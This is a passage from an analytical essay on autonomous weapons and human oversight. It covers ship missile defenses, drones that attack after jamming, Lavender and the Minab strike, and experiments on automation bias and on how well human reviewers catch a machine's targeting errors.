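The time is this short partly because the radar sits so low. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 8,000 meters would detect either missile from about 378 kilometers, giving 21 minutes' warning of the slow one and seven of the fast one. A navy that wants people to approve each shot could use aircraft to gain some of the time they need. But it can't keep an aircraft over every ship, and an enemy may launch from much closer.

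### Phalanx, Aegis and the people who switch them on

Phalanx is the gun a ship uses when its other defenses have missed. It combines a six-barreled 20-millimeter cannon, a search radar and a tracking radar on one mount. The search radar looks for anything approaching fast enough on a course that would hit the ship. The tracking radar then follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. In manual mode, a sailor has to press a button to fire, but the system does everything else. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a sailor presses another button to hold fire.

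The Phalanx gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometers, which a missile at 300 meters per second crosses in five seconds. CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship.

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, controls longer-range missiles and gives the crew finer choices. Scharre describes four modes in *Army of None*. One is manual, and in two others the computer does progressively more of the preparation but a person must still authorize the launch. The ship fires without further approval only in the fourth mode, "Auto-Special", and only at tracks that match rules the crew wrote beforehand. These rules may specify speed, height, direction and whether the track has identified itself as friendly. A crew can let the ship fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles but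 require human approval to fire at aircraft. A physical switch can also prevent any launch, whatever the computer recommends.

The captain decides when a ship may use these automatic modes, usually through standing orders, and the tactical action officer on watch gives the order. So a person still makes a decision, but it covers a class of threats over the coming minutes or hours. This is a little like predelegation, with a machine in place of the junior commander.

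Crews leave the automatic modes off most of the time because friendly helicopters and airliners also fly near ships, but this can leave a ship exposed to missiles. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. The gun sits near the stern, however, and may not have had a clear shot anyway. Leaving the gun on can endanger friendly ships. In February 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Having a person approve each shot wouldn't necessarily prevent such accidents, and it didn't on the *Vincennes*.

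### Why missile defense draws little protest

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defenses, which it says have been in service for over 20 years. Few people want to ban them. The ICRC's proposals would leave most of them legal, and American policy exempts supervised ones from senior review.

The main reason is that these weapons shoot at incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard whose dignity a machine could offend or who could surrender. Nothing else at sea looks much like an incoming missile to a radar that measures speed and course. If the crew wrongly hold fire, they are the ones who die. The case is weaker when the same automatic mode may also engage aircraft, which carry people and which Patriot batteries have shot down by mistake.

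The argument from speed is weaker still on land. POST also describes fixed guns that can aim and fire automatically at approaching people or vehicles. Israel uses them on its borders, and South Korea has tried them out. Their defenders can call them defensive too, and they may save on guards. But speed doesn't justify them, because somebody walking toward a fence from a kilometer away takes about 11 minutes to arrive, which gives a guard time to look, shout a warning and call an officer.

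### When the drone loses its pilot

A small attack drone normally needs two radio signals, one to carry the pilot's commands and one to send back video. Jammers drown out these signals with noise, and hills or buildings can block them as the drone dives. The pilot then loses control in the last few seconds, when control matters most.

Ukrainian units have largely solved this problem with software that steers the drone after the link fails, according to Trench Art. They adopted it on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software locks on to its image and steers the drone to it. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes this "last-mile navigation" as the clearest example of AI making a difference on the battlefield.

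A person still decides to fire in these attacks, so the human is in the loop by the usual definition, as with a fire-and-forget missile. The pilot loses only the chance to abort if a civilian appears after the link is lost, and with a blank screen the pilot would not have seen the civilian anyway. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let software finish an attack, but it doesn't justify letting software choose the target.

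The harder case is a drone that loses contact before anyone has found it a target. It can go home, crash, or search by itself, and an army that jamming has held back for months will be tempted to let it search. Both sides also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

Ukraine has a severe shortage of drone pilots. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and some have 30 percent. Meanwhile, a one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400. As defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov wanted first to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually to make the drones fully autonomous.

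Flying a drone takes a pilot's full attention for the whole flight, while approving its target may take seconds. If software does the flying, one person could approve targets for many drones. The Register (2018) described a project that aimed to let one person supervise four drone missions at once. An army short of pilots therefore has good reason to automate the flying, but much less reason to remove human approval unless the link to the drone is also jammed. Some advocates consider it a moral duty to remove soldiers from danger, but that only requires the pilot to be away from the fighting.

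### What drones have chosen for themselves

For most of the war neither side went much further than this. CSIS's earlier study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. By April 2026 Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, thought Russia probably had used a fully autonomous system in combat. She made the claim in one of two reports on Russian military AI that she discusses in The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*.

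The best-documented case came on July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the New York Times investigation, operators had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and left it to pick the exact target there, such as a propane tank, which its software had learned to recognize. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a nearby building.

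Ukrainian investigators say the drones in this attack had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the six or so drones was transmitting. They found a small commercial Nvidia computer inside, with unencrypted images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. But Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The missing antennas are the strongest evidence, since nobody can steer a drone by radio if it can't receive a signal.

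It is not clear that the drone was fully autonomous, though *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and many other reports call it that. A person chose the gas station, and under the American definitions a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one station are a "specific target group" and that the drone was only semi-autonomous. Whoever chose a gas station in a city had already put civilians at risk, and having a person approve the particular tank would not have changed that. A pilot with a working video link might have flown around the building, though perhaps only to hit the tanks.

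The evidence from Bakhmut is much thinner. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which relays reports in Ars Technica and New Scientist, describes the attack as a one-time test. The quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Human-piloted drones then inspected the area and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the quadcopters, concluded that they had killed the soldiers. That is plausible, but the soldiers may have died some other way, and a manufacturer has an interest in the result. Nobody has shown how the quadcopters compared with human pilots at choosing or hitting targets. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same report said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

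Meduza reports that, according to Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths had been reported as of late August.

### Arkin's argument for machines without fear

Arkin, who ran a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a machine could follow the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers do. His reason was that designers could program it not to fire when firing would break those laws.

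A soldier who sees a stranger reach into a coat may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait until it is shot at, because losing it costs only money, and it does not act out of revenge. Frightened people also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the *Vincennes* shootdown, and machines need not have it. He also hoped that robots working beside soldiers would record abuses, and that the soldiers would behave better because they knew this. He drew on the same 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq that Shay used to argue against armed robots.

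He also designed the "ethical governor", software that sits between the choice of a target and the weapon. It unlocks the weapon only if the attack breaks none of the prohibitions in its memory and at least one order calls for the attack. It then searches for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and withholds fire if the harm would still be too great.

The governor can only apply rules to what the sensors detect. A prohibition on shooting the wounded is useless if the machine can't recognize that someone is wounded. Arkin knew this and supported a moratorium until machines could be shown to do better than soldiers. He also expected the first uses to be narrow and alongside troops. His claim was about what engineers might achieve, so the failures of today's drones don't refute it, and it isn't a reason to field them.

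Much of the benefit Arkin describes comes from not having a frightened person at the scene, and remote control provides that too. The operator of the Ukrainian ground robot that held an intersection for 45 days was in no danger from the soldiers in front of it. Operators can still be angry, tired or careless, and they still need a radio link, so Arkin's machine, if it worked, would have some advantage over a remote operator, though a smaller one than over an infantryman.

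Critics also doubt that a machine's calm makes war more humane. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites work with the military ethicist Neil Renic arguing that these systems can erode moral restraint. A machine that feels no anger also feels no reluctance, so it is only as restrained as the people who set its rules, and in the Bakhmut test the rule was to attack everything.

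There is little evidence for or against Arkin's idea. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm increased when the United States first used AI in targeting in Somalia, and saw no sign that the AI had reduced it. This does not test Arkin's idea, because the software helped people choose targets and the increase could have had other causes. But it is evidence against the assumption that adding AI to targeting makes it more humane. A fair test would compare machines and soldiers in the same situations, using an accurate count of deaths.

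### British and American plans

In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticized Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans more autonomous targeting. He also raised concerns about human control.

Such worries about British policy date back to at least 2018, when The Register covered a report on Taranis, an experimental British drone that could search for targets by itself. The report warned that the rule allowing only humans to authorize firing "could change." These accounts come from critics, so they are better evidence of critics' fears than of ministers' decisions.

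The ministry says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon," but it requires only "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* quotes both statements and calls the second "vague to the point of meaninglessness." The second statement doesn't specify that a person must choose the target, so Britain could probably let software do so in some settings without changing the policy's wording, much as the Pentagon can under "appropriate levels of human judgment."

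Money and partnerships are pushing toward weapons that fire without waiting for a person. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data. A month later, it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

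Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It would be the United States' twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct American forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of November 30 that schedules the command to begin operating on October 1, 2027. The Pentagon is to choose a commander by January 7. The command needs authorization from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass a law.

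Despite the name, the command's approved mission is mostly to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The part Vincent quotes doesn't cover who decides to fire, and many of the drones will presumably have pilots on the ground. The command could still influence that decision, because it would be a natural place to train operators and write their procedures.

In a September memo, Hegseth also told officials to treat delays in approving defenses against drones as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). These approvals are for equipment, radio frequencies and safety reviews, not for firing. But if officials rush the safety reviews, commanders will know less about the weapons they set to fire automatically.

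### Who sets the deadline

A ship's crew under missile attack has little time to decide because the enemy chose when to fire. A commander planning a strike on a building usually sets the schedule, and can generally take another day to check the target because it won't move.

American forces did not take that day before they bombed a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. The strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, and Cole and Wilkinson write that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that officials had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and that they did this in a few days when such work once took weeks or months.

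That work can be divided among more people. If each target needed two hours of checking, a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours, which about 83 teams working around the clock could finish in a day. The Pentagon could find that many analysts if it thought the checking important enough. Adding ten officers to the combat information center would not give a ship's captain more time against a fast missile, because each officer would still have at most 10 seconds.

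The military advantage of speed comes from the campaign as a whole and rarely depends on striking a particular building before somebody has checked it. Commanders have reason to hurry an attack, because a heavy first blow can keep an enemy from recovering and missile launchers may scatter once the bombing starts. But a plan can put the launchers first and leave a doubtful building for later.

Moving targets fall in between. If a launcher will drive off in ten minutes, a 30-second approval takes a twentieth of the time available. Most of the rest goes on finding the launcher, passing reports between headquarters and waiting for the weapon to arrive. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) recommends that armies delegate more authority and change their procedures as well as buy technology. Moving approval from a general several levels up to the officer watching the video could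 save more time than removing approval altogether.

Even in defense, the problem is sometimes too few operators rather than too little time. The propeller-driven attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities fly at about 50 meters per second and take ten minutes to cover 30 kilometers. A person could approve an interception well before the last moments, when only a computer can steer fast enough. But hundreds of drones may come in one night. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in such an attack could lead to more deaths than letting supervised interceptors fire under set rules. That seems right when there are too few operators. For the people under those drones, a slow decision is the greater danger, which is a good answer to Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, who told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions "will inevitably mean more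 civilian casualties."

Cole's warning fits offensive targeting better. The Queen Mary article cites a think tank's estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour." That is one every 3.6 seconds, which is less time than the ship's crew have to respond to a supersonic missile. In a planned strike, no enemy forces the team to work that fast.

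## Whether the person catches the machine's mistakes

Extra time to check a target helps only if the person checking finds the errors. The humanitarian groups, the Pentagon and Arkin disagree about how much to rely on people, but they all make assumptions about how people respond to false information from a computer.

People can err by accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias, or by rejecting output that deserved more trust, which is called algorithm aversion.

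### Approval without judgment

Anthropic's refusal to supply models for fully autonomous weapons implied that a person's approval was the main safeguard. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Villar argues that such approval can be a "nominal input" with no legal or moral thought behind it.

She argues that whether an analyst can make the legal judgment depends on what the software shows. To decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, and so may lawfully be attacked, somebody has to consider what that civilian is doing at the time. An analyst can still do this if the software only gathers and displays reports. But some software picks out the features it classes as relevant, correlates them and presents only the resulting target. The analyst then sees a conclusion without the circumstances needed to check it, and so can't make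 the legal judgment, however conscientious they are.

This is convincing when the analyst sees only the finished target. An analyst who can open the underlying reports, and has time to read them, can check the machine's proposal as they would a tip from an informant. Villar also thinks armies keep a person in the loop to make controversial weapons look legitimate. Some may, but armies also want the software because it is fast, and that would be enough to explain its spread.

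Empty approval can also be unfair to the person who gives it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, but they suddenly had to control an aircraft whose behavior confused them, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

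Sparrow worried that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. Elish worries that someone will be blamed unfairly, and an officer who signs off on hundreds of machine-made targets a day could easily be that person.

### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union received warnings from its satellites. A siren went off and a screen showed the word "launch". The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

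A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Petrov could use only a few minutes of that, because his superiors needed the rest to decide what to do. He telephoned them and reported a false alarm. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been absolutely sure the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

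Petrov had several reasons to doubt the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The warning system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. The staff watching the satellite images saw no missile. The ground radars showed nothing either, although they would not have detected a real missile until some minutes later. He was also an engineer who knew the system well, and he later said colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on.

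Petrov caught the machine's mistake in very little time because he had evidence from outside the machine and knew how it might fail. As with Arkhipov, it mattered a good deal who happened to be there. But Petrov did not hold the decision to fire. Other officers stood between him and the Soviet leaders, and they might also have doubted the warning, so saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role.

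### The airliner and the *Vincennes*

In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data from the ship's computer. On the morning of 3 July, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still pointed at the airport. Others called out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered his crew to fire less than four minutes after learning of it.

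Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. It had the correct height and code but didn't combine them to conclude that the aircraft was an airliner. The ship's label for the aircraft was "unknown, assumed enemy", because of the airport it had come from. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show height, so somebody had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was going up or down.

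So the crew mostly misread their instruments rather than overruling the machine. Investigators attributed this to stress and to the crew interpreting what they heard to fit the attack they expected. Work's hope that better automation would have prevented the disaster seems reasonable. A large arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough, and Rogers would still have decided whether to fire.

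### Patriot crews who trusted the system

The Patriot shootings in 2003 are closer to automation bias. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

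The crew had little to check the computer against. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no data link to its headquarters because some of its communications equipment was still in transit. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the accident says the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also says that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

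On 2 April another battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, so it could not fire at once. An officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness, apparently meaning only to prepare. Once they were ready, the system fired without a further order and killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy fighter.

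*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and the Army's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse. Such errors were especially dangerous because there were thousands of coalition flights and only a handful of Iraqi missiles, so even a computer that rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile would mostly endanger its own side.

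A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, but the crew knew little that the computer had not told them.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The people who approved targets in Gaza usually had no missile coming at them, but some reportedly checked even less. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian site +972, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to attack. They said that in the first weeks of the war a program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army let officers adopt its lists without examining why the machine had chosen someone or the raw intelligence behind the choice.

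One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. According to a longer excerpt of the report reposted by iSideWith, that figure came from intelligence staff, who had checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. Common Dreams quotes an officer from the same investigation, identified only as "B.", who said he had "zero added value" as a human.

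If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. Checking a target's sex would catch the machine's mistake if it had marked a woman, but would miss every man it had wrongly marked as a militant.

The Israeli army disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one, and it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

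The two accounts of checking do not strictly contradict each other, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they say they did. The accounts do conflict on whether Lavender makes predictions, and other evidence favors the officers. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, cites three people familiar with the systems who said that Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often could raise the score.

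The Post describes more varied checking than Abraham does. Vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours, it reports. Citing the Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. But the Post also found that the army had cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one at the start of the war. It also found that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and that at times the only check was that the target was male. So 20 seconds probably wasn't the general rule, but some checks do seem to have been about that cursory. Nearly all the sources in both investigations are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify Abraham's.

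The Post also reports that an individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Any commander who approved these targets without knowing that a machine was involved could hardly look out for its typical mistakes.

Automation bias doesn't explain all of this, because the army decided how many sources it required and how many errors it would tolerate. +972 Magazine later stressed that experts saw the deaths as the result of human decisions. An officer instructed to accept the list may do so without believing it is accurate, and better training wouldn't help much if the instruction stayed the same.

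### The school at Minab

It isn't clear that AI made the error behind the strike on the school in Minab, which has become the standard example of an AI targeting error.

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. AP News (2026) reported on 1 July that at least one American missile had hit the school, and that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. Twelve days later, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The administration had still not released them in late September.

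Officials have said more in private, and they agree on the main cause. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported the preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An official and another person familiar with the targeting broadly confirmed this to the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air Force Times, citing CNN, reported that the data had not been updated to show the school.

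AI certainly had a part in the wider campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. What Maven did with this particular target is in dispute:

| Claim about AI's part | Who makes it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm identified the target | Cole and Wilkinson, as something "reportedly" so | Weak, since other accounts trace the target to an old database |
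| People made the error and AI did not | Unnamed sources in Semafor | Plausible for the choice of target, but it leaves open who or what should have caught the error |
| Overreliance on AI was one of several causes | Officials involved in the Pentagon's review, speaking to Bloomberg | The most specific, but the review is unreleased |

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab was a fixed site the military already knew about. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's later findings. Its headline overstates the article, which lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts alongside the reliance on AI. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’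 behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, also attributes its account to officials involved in the investigation.

Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's could both be right. People may have put the site on the list years ago, and officers in 2026 may then have relied on software for a check that analysts used to do by hand. In that case AI replaced the person who might have noticed the school, but did not choose it as a target.

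The mistake should not have been hard to notice. Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If they are right, people saw the danger but couldn't stop the target list from being used.

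According to Futurism's summary, officials told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", regardless of what the investigation found about AI. This fits the pattern Elish describes, though it isn't necessarily unfair, since people did control whether the database was up to date. But "human error" could mean the analyst who approved a stale entry in a hurry or the leaders who set the pace and cut the staff, and only the analyst is in a crumple zone. A log of who last looked at a picture of the site, and when, would help settle whose error it was. The Senate committee's bill would require such records for autonomous weapons, though Maven might not count as one.

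Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What experiments have measured

Accidents show that people can fail to catch a machine's mistakes, but not how often they do. To measure the rate, researchers have to give many people false advice and count how many follow it.

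The largest such test in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on three features of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft and some of the features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, and whether they said the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in training.

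Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent among those with the least background, 25 percent among those with a little, and 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, which they say fades as people learn what AI gets wrong.

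These figures are for changing an answer, which is the right thing to do when the advice is correct, so they show who listens to an AI more than who falls for its mistakes. The participants also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice rounds with no time limit, where guessing would have given 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to resist advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had been to university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

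The cadets did much better than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where anyone who looked carefully could see the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent and 18.2 percent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44 percent of them, there would be about 519 easier rounds with advice, and the researchers counted 516. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having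 rejected correct advice. The same problem probably makes the rates for following bad advice too low, because some participants were already wrong and had no right answer to give up.

The gap between the cadets and the public is large enough to remain despite this, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 percent right compared with the public's 52 percent. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers think military education helped but say they cannot prove it. They want to test sergeants and mid-career officers next.

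Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when it was not. In the experiment, this label had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, so the finding is less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest. They see it as well-calibrated trust, which it often would be outside the laboratory, but an officer who relies on a supplier's assurances in the same way is at risk if those assurances are false.

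The cadets also had advantages that a reviewer in a war may lack. They formed their own opinion before they heard the machine's, from a picture they could judge for themselves, and no one was shooting at them. They managed this with ten seconds or less per picture. A short look can be enough when the evidence is on the screen and the question is simple. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a Lavender target had longer, but he could not tell from what he looked at whether the man was a militant. Participants in the harder rounds had the same problem, because one feature was completely hidden. The researchers left those rounds out of their error analysis because nobody could have verified the answer.

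### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate in the Lavender report. A review's effect depends on how many of those 100 it catches. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Review | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.0 percent |
| One reviewer who catches 10 percent of errors | 90 | 9.1 percent |
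| One reviewer who catches 60 percent | 40 | 4.3 percent |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 60 percent | 16 | 1.7 percent |

The reviewers in the second and third rows are equally in the loop, since a person approved every strike carried out in both cases. But the better reviewer stops 50 more wrong attacks.

At 20 seconds a target, one person can review the whole list in about five and a half hours. At three minutes, the shortest vetting time the Post reported, the work takes 50 hours, though ten people could finish it in five.

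The last row holds only if the reviewers are independent. If the second reviewer sees the same screen as the first, along with the first reviewer's approval, both will tend to miss the same errors, and two reviewers may catch hardly more than one would.

Review can also block strikes on good targets, which the table leaves out. A reviewer who wrongly refused 5 percent of the 900 good targets would let 45 of them go, at least until somebody looked again. That would be serious if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a city, but much less so if it were a suspected junior militant asleep at home with his family.

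### What a reviewer needs

The cases suggest that time matters less by itself than people think, although it is the condition they mention most. The Patriot crew had about a minute and Rogers had less than four. Petrov also had only a few minutes, but he judged correctly. The planners of the Minab strike apparently had days, but they missed an error that had been in the database for years. Time helps if the reviewer has information to look up and may spend longer on doubtful targets instead of giving each one the same 20 seconds.

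Independent information seems to matter more. Petrov could check the satellites' warning against radars that had detected nothing and against what he knew of nuclear strategy. The Patriot crew had no link to headquarters and no signal from the aircraft. A recent picture or a second source helps a reviewer more than a confidence score, because the score comes from the same machine and may reflect the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people verify the output themselves. Some explanations from the machine increased misplaced trust. Analysts could record their own judgment before seeing the software's, as the cadets did. This would take longer, and it wouldn't work for targets that people would have missed without the software.

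The information still has to reach the person in a form they can use under stress. A small display on the *Vincennes* showed the aircraft's correct altitude as a changing number, but the crew was already in a gunfight.

A reviewer must also be free to refuse. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to question the computer. In a targeting cell the pressure may be milder. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, tired people will approve. A reviewer who refuses a real target may also have to answer for it when the launcher fires the next day, while one who approves a false target can say that the machine recommended it. Commanders can change this by treating refusals as normal and checking why a reviewer never refuses anything. They also have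 to act when reviewers raise valid objections, as analysts reportedly did when they warned that the Iranian target data were old.

The operator's workload also has to be tolerable. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. Better software can make this worse, because people stop checking when they rarely find an error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

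Better software can still reduce the number of wrong attacks, even if the reviewer becomes less attentive. If only 10 of the 1,000 targets were wrong and a bored reviewer caught only one, 9 wrong attacks would go ahead, compared with 40 under the careful reviewer in the table. But the bored reviewer would contribute very little, and the army should not count on the approval as a safeguard.

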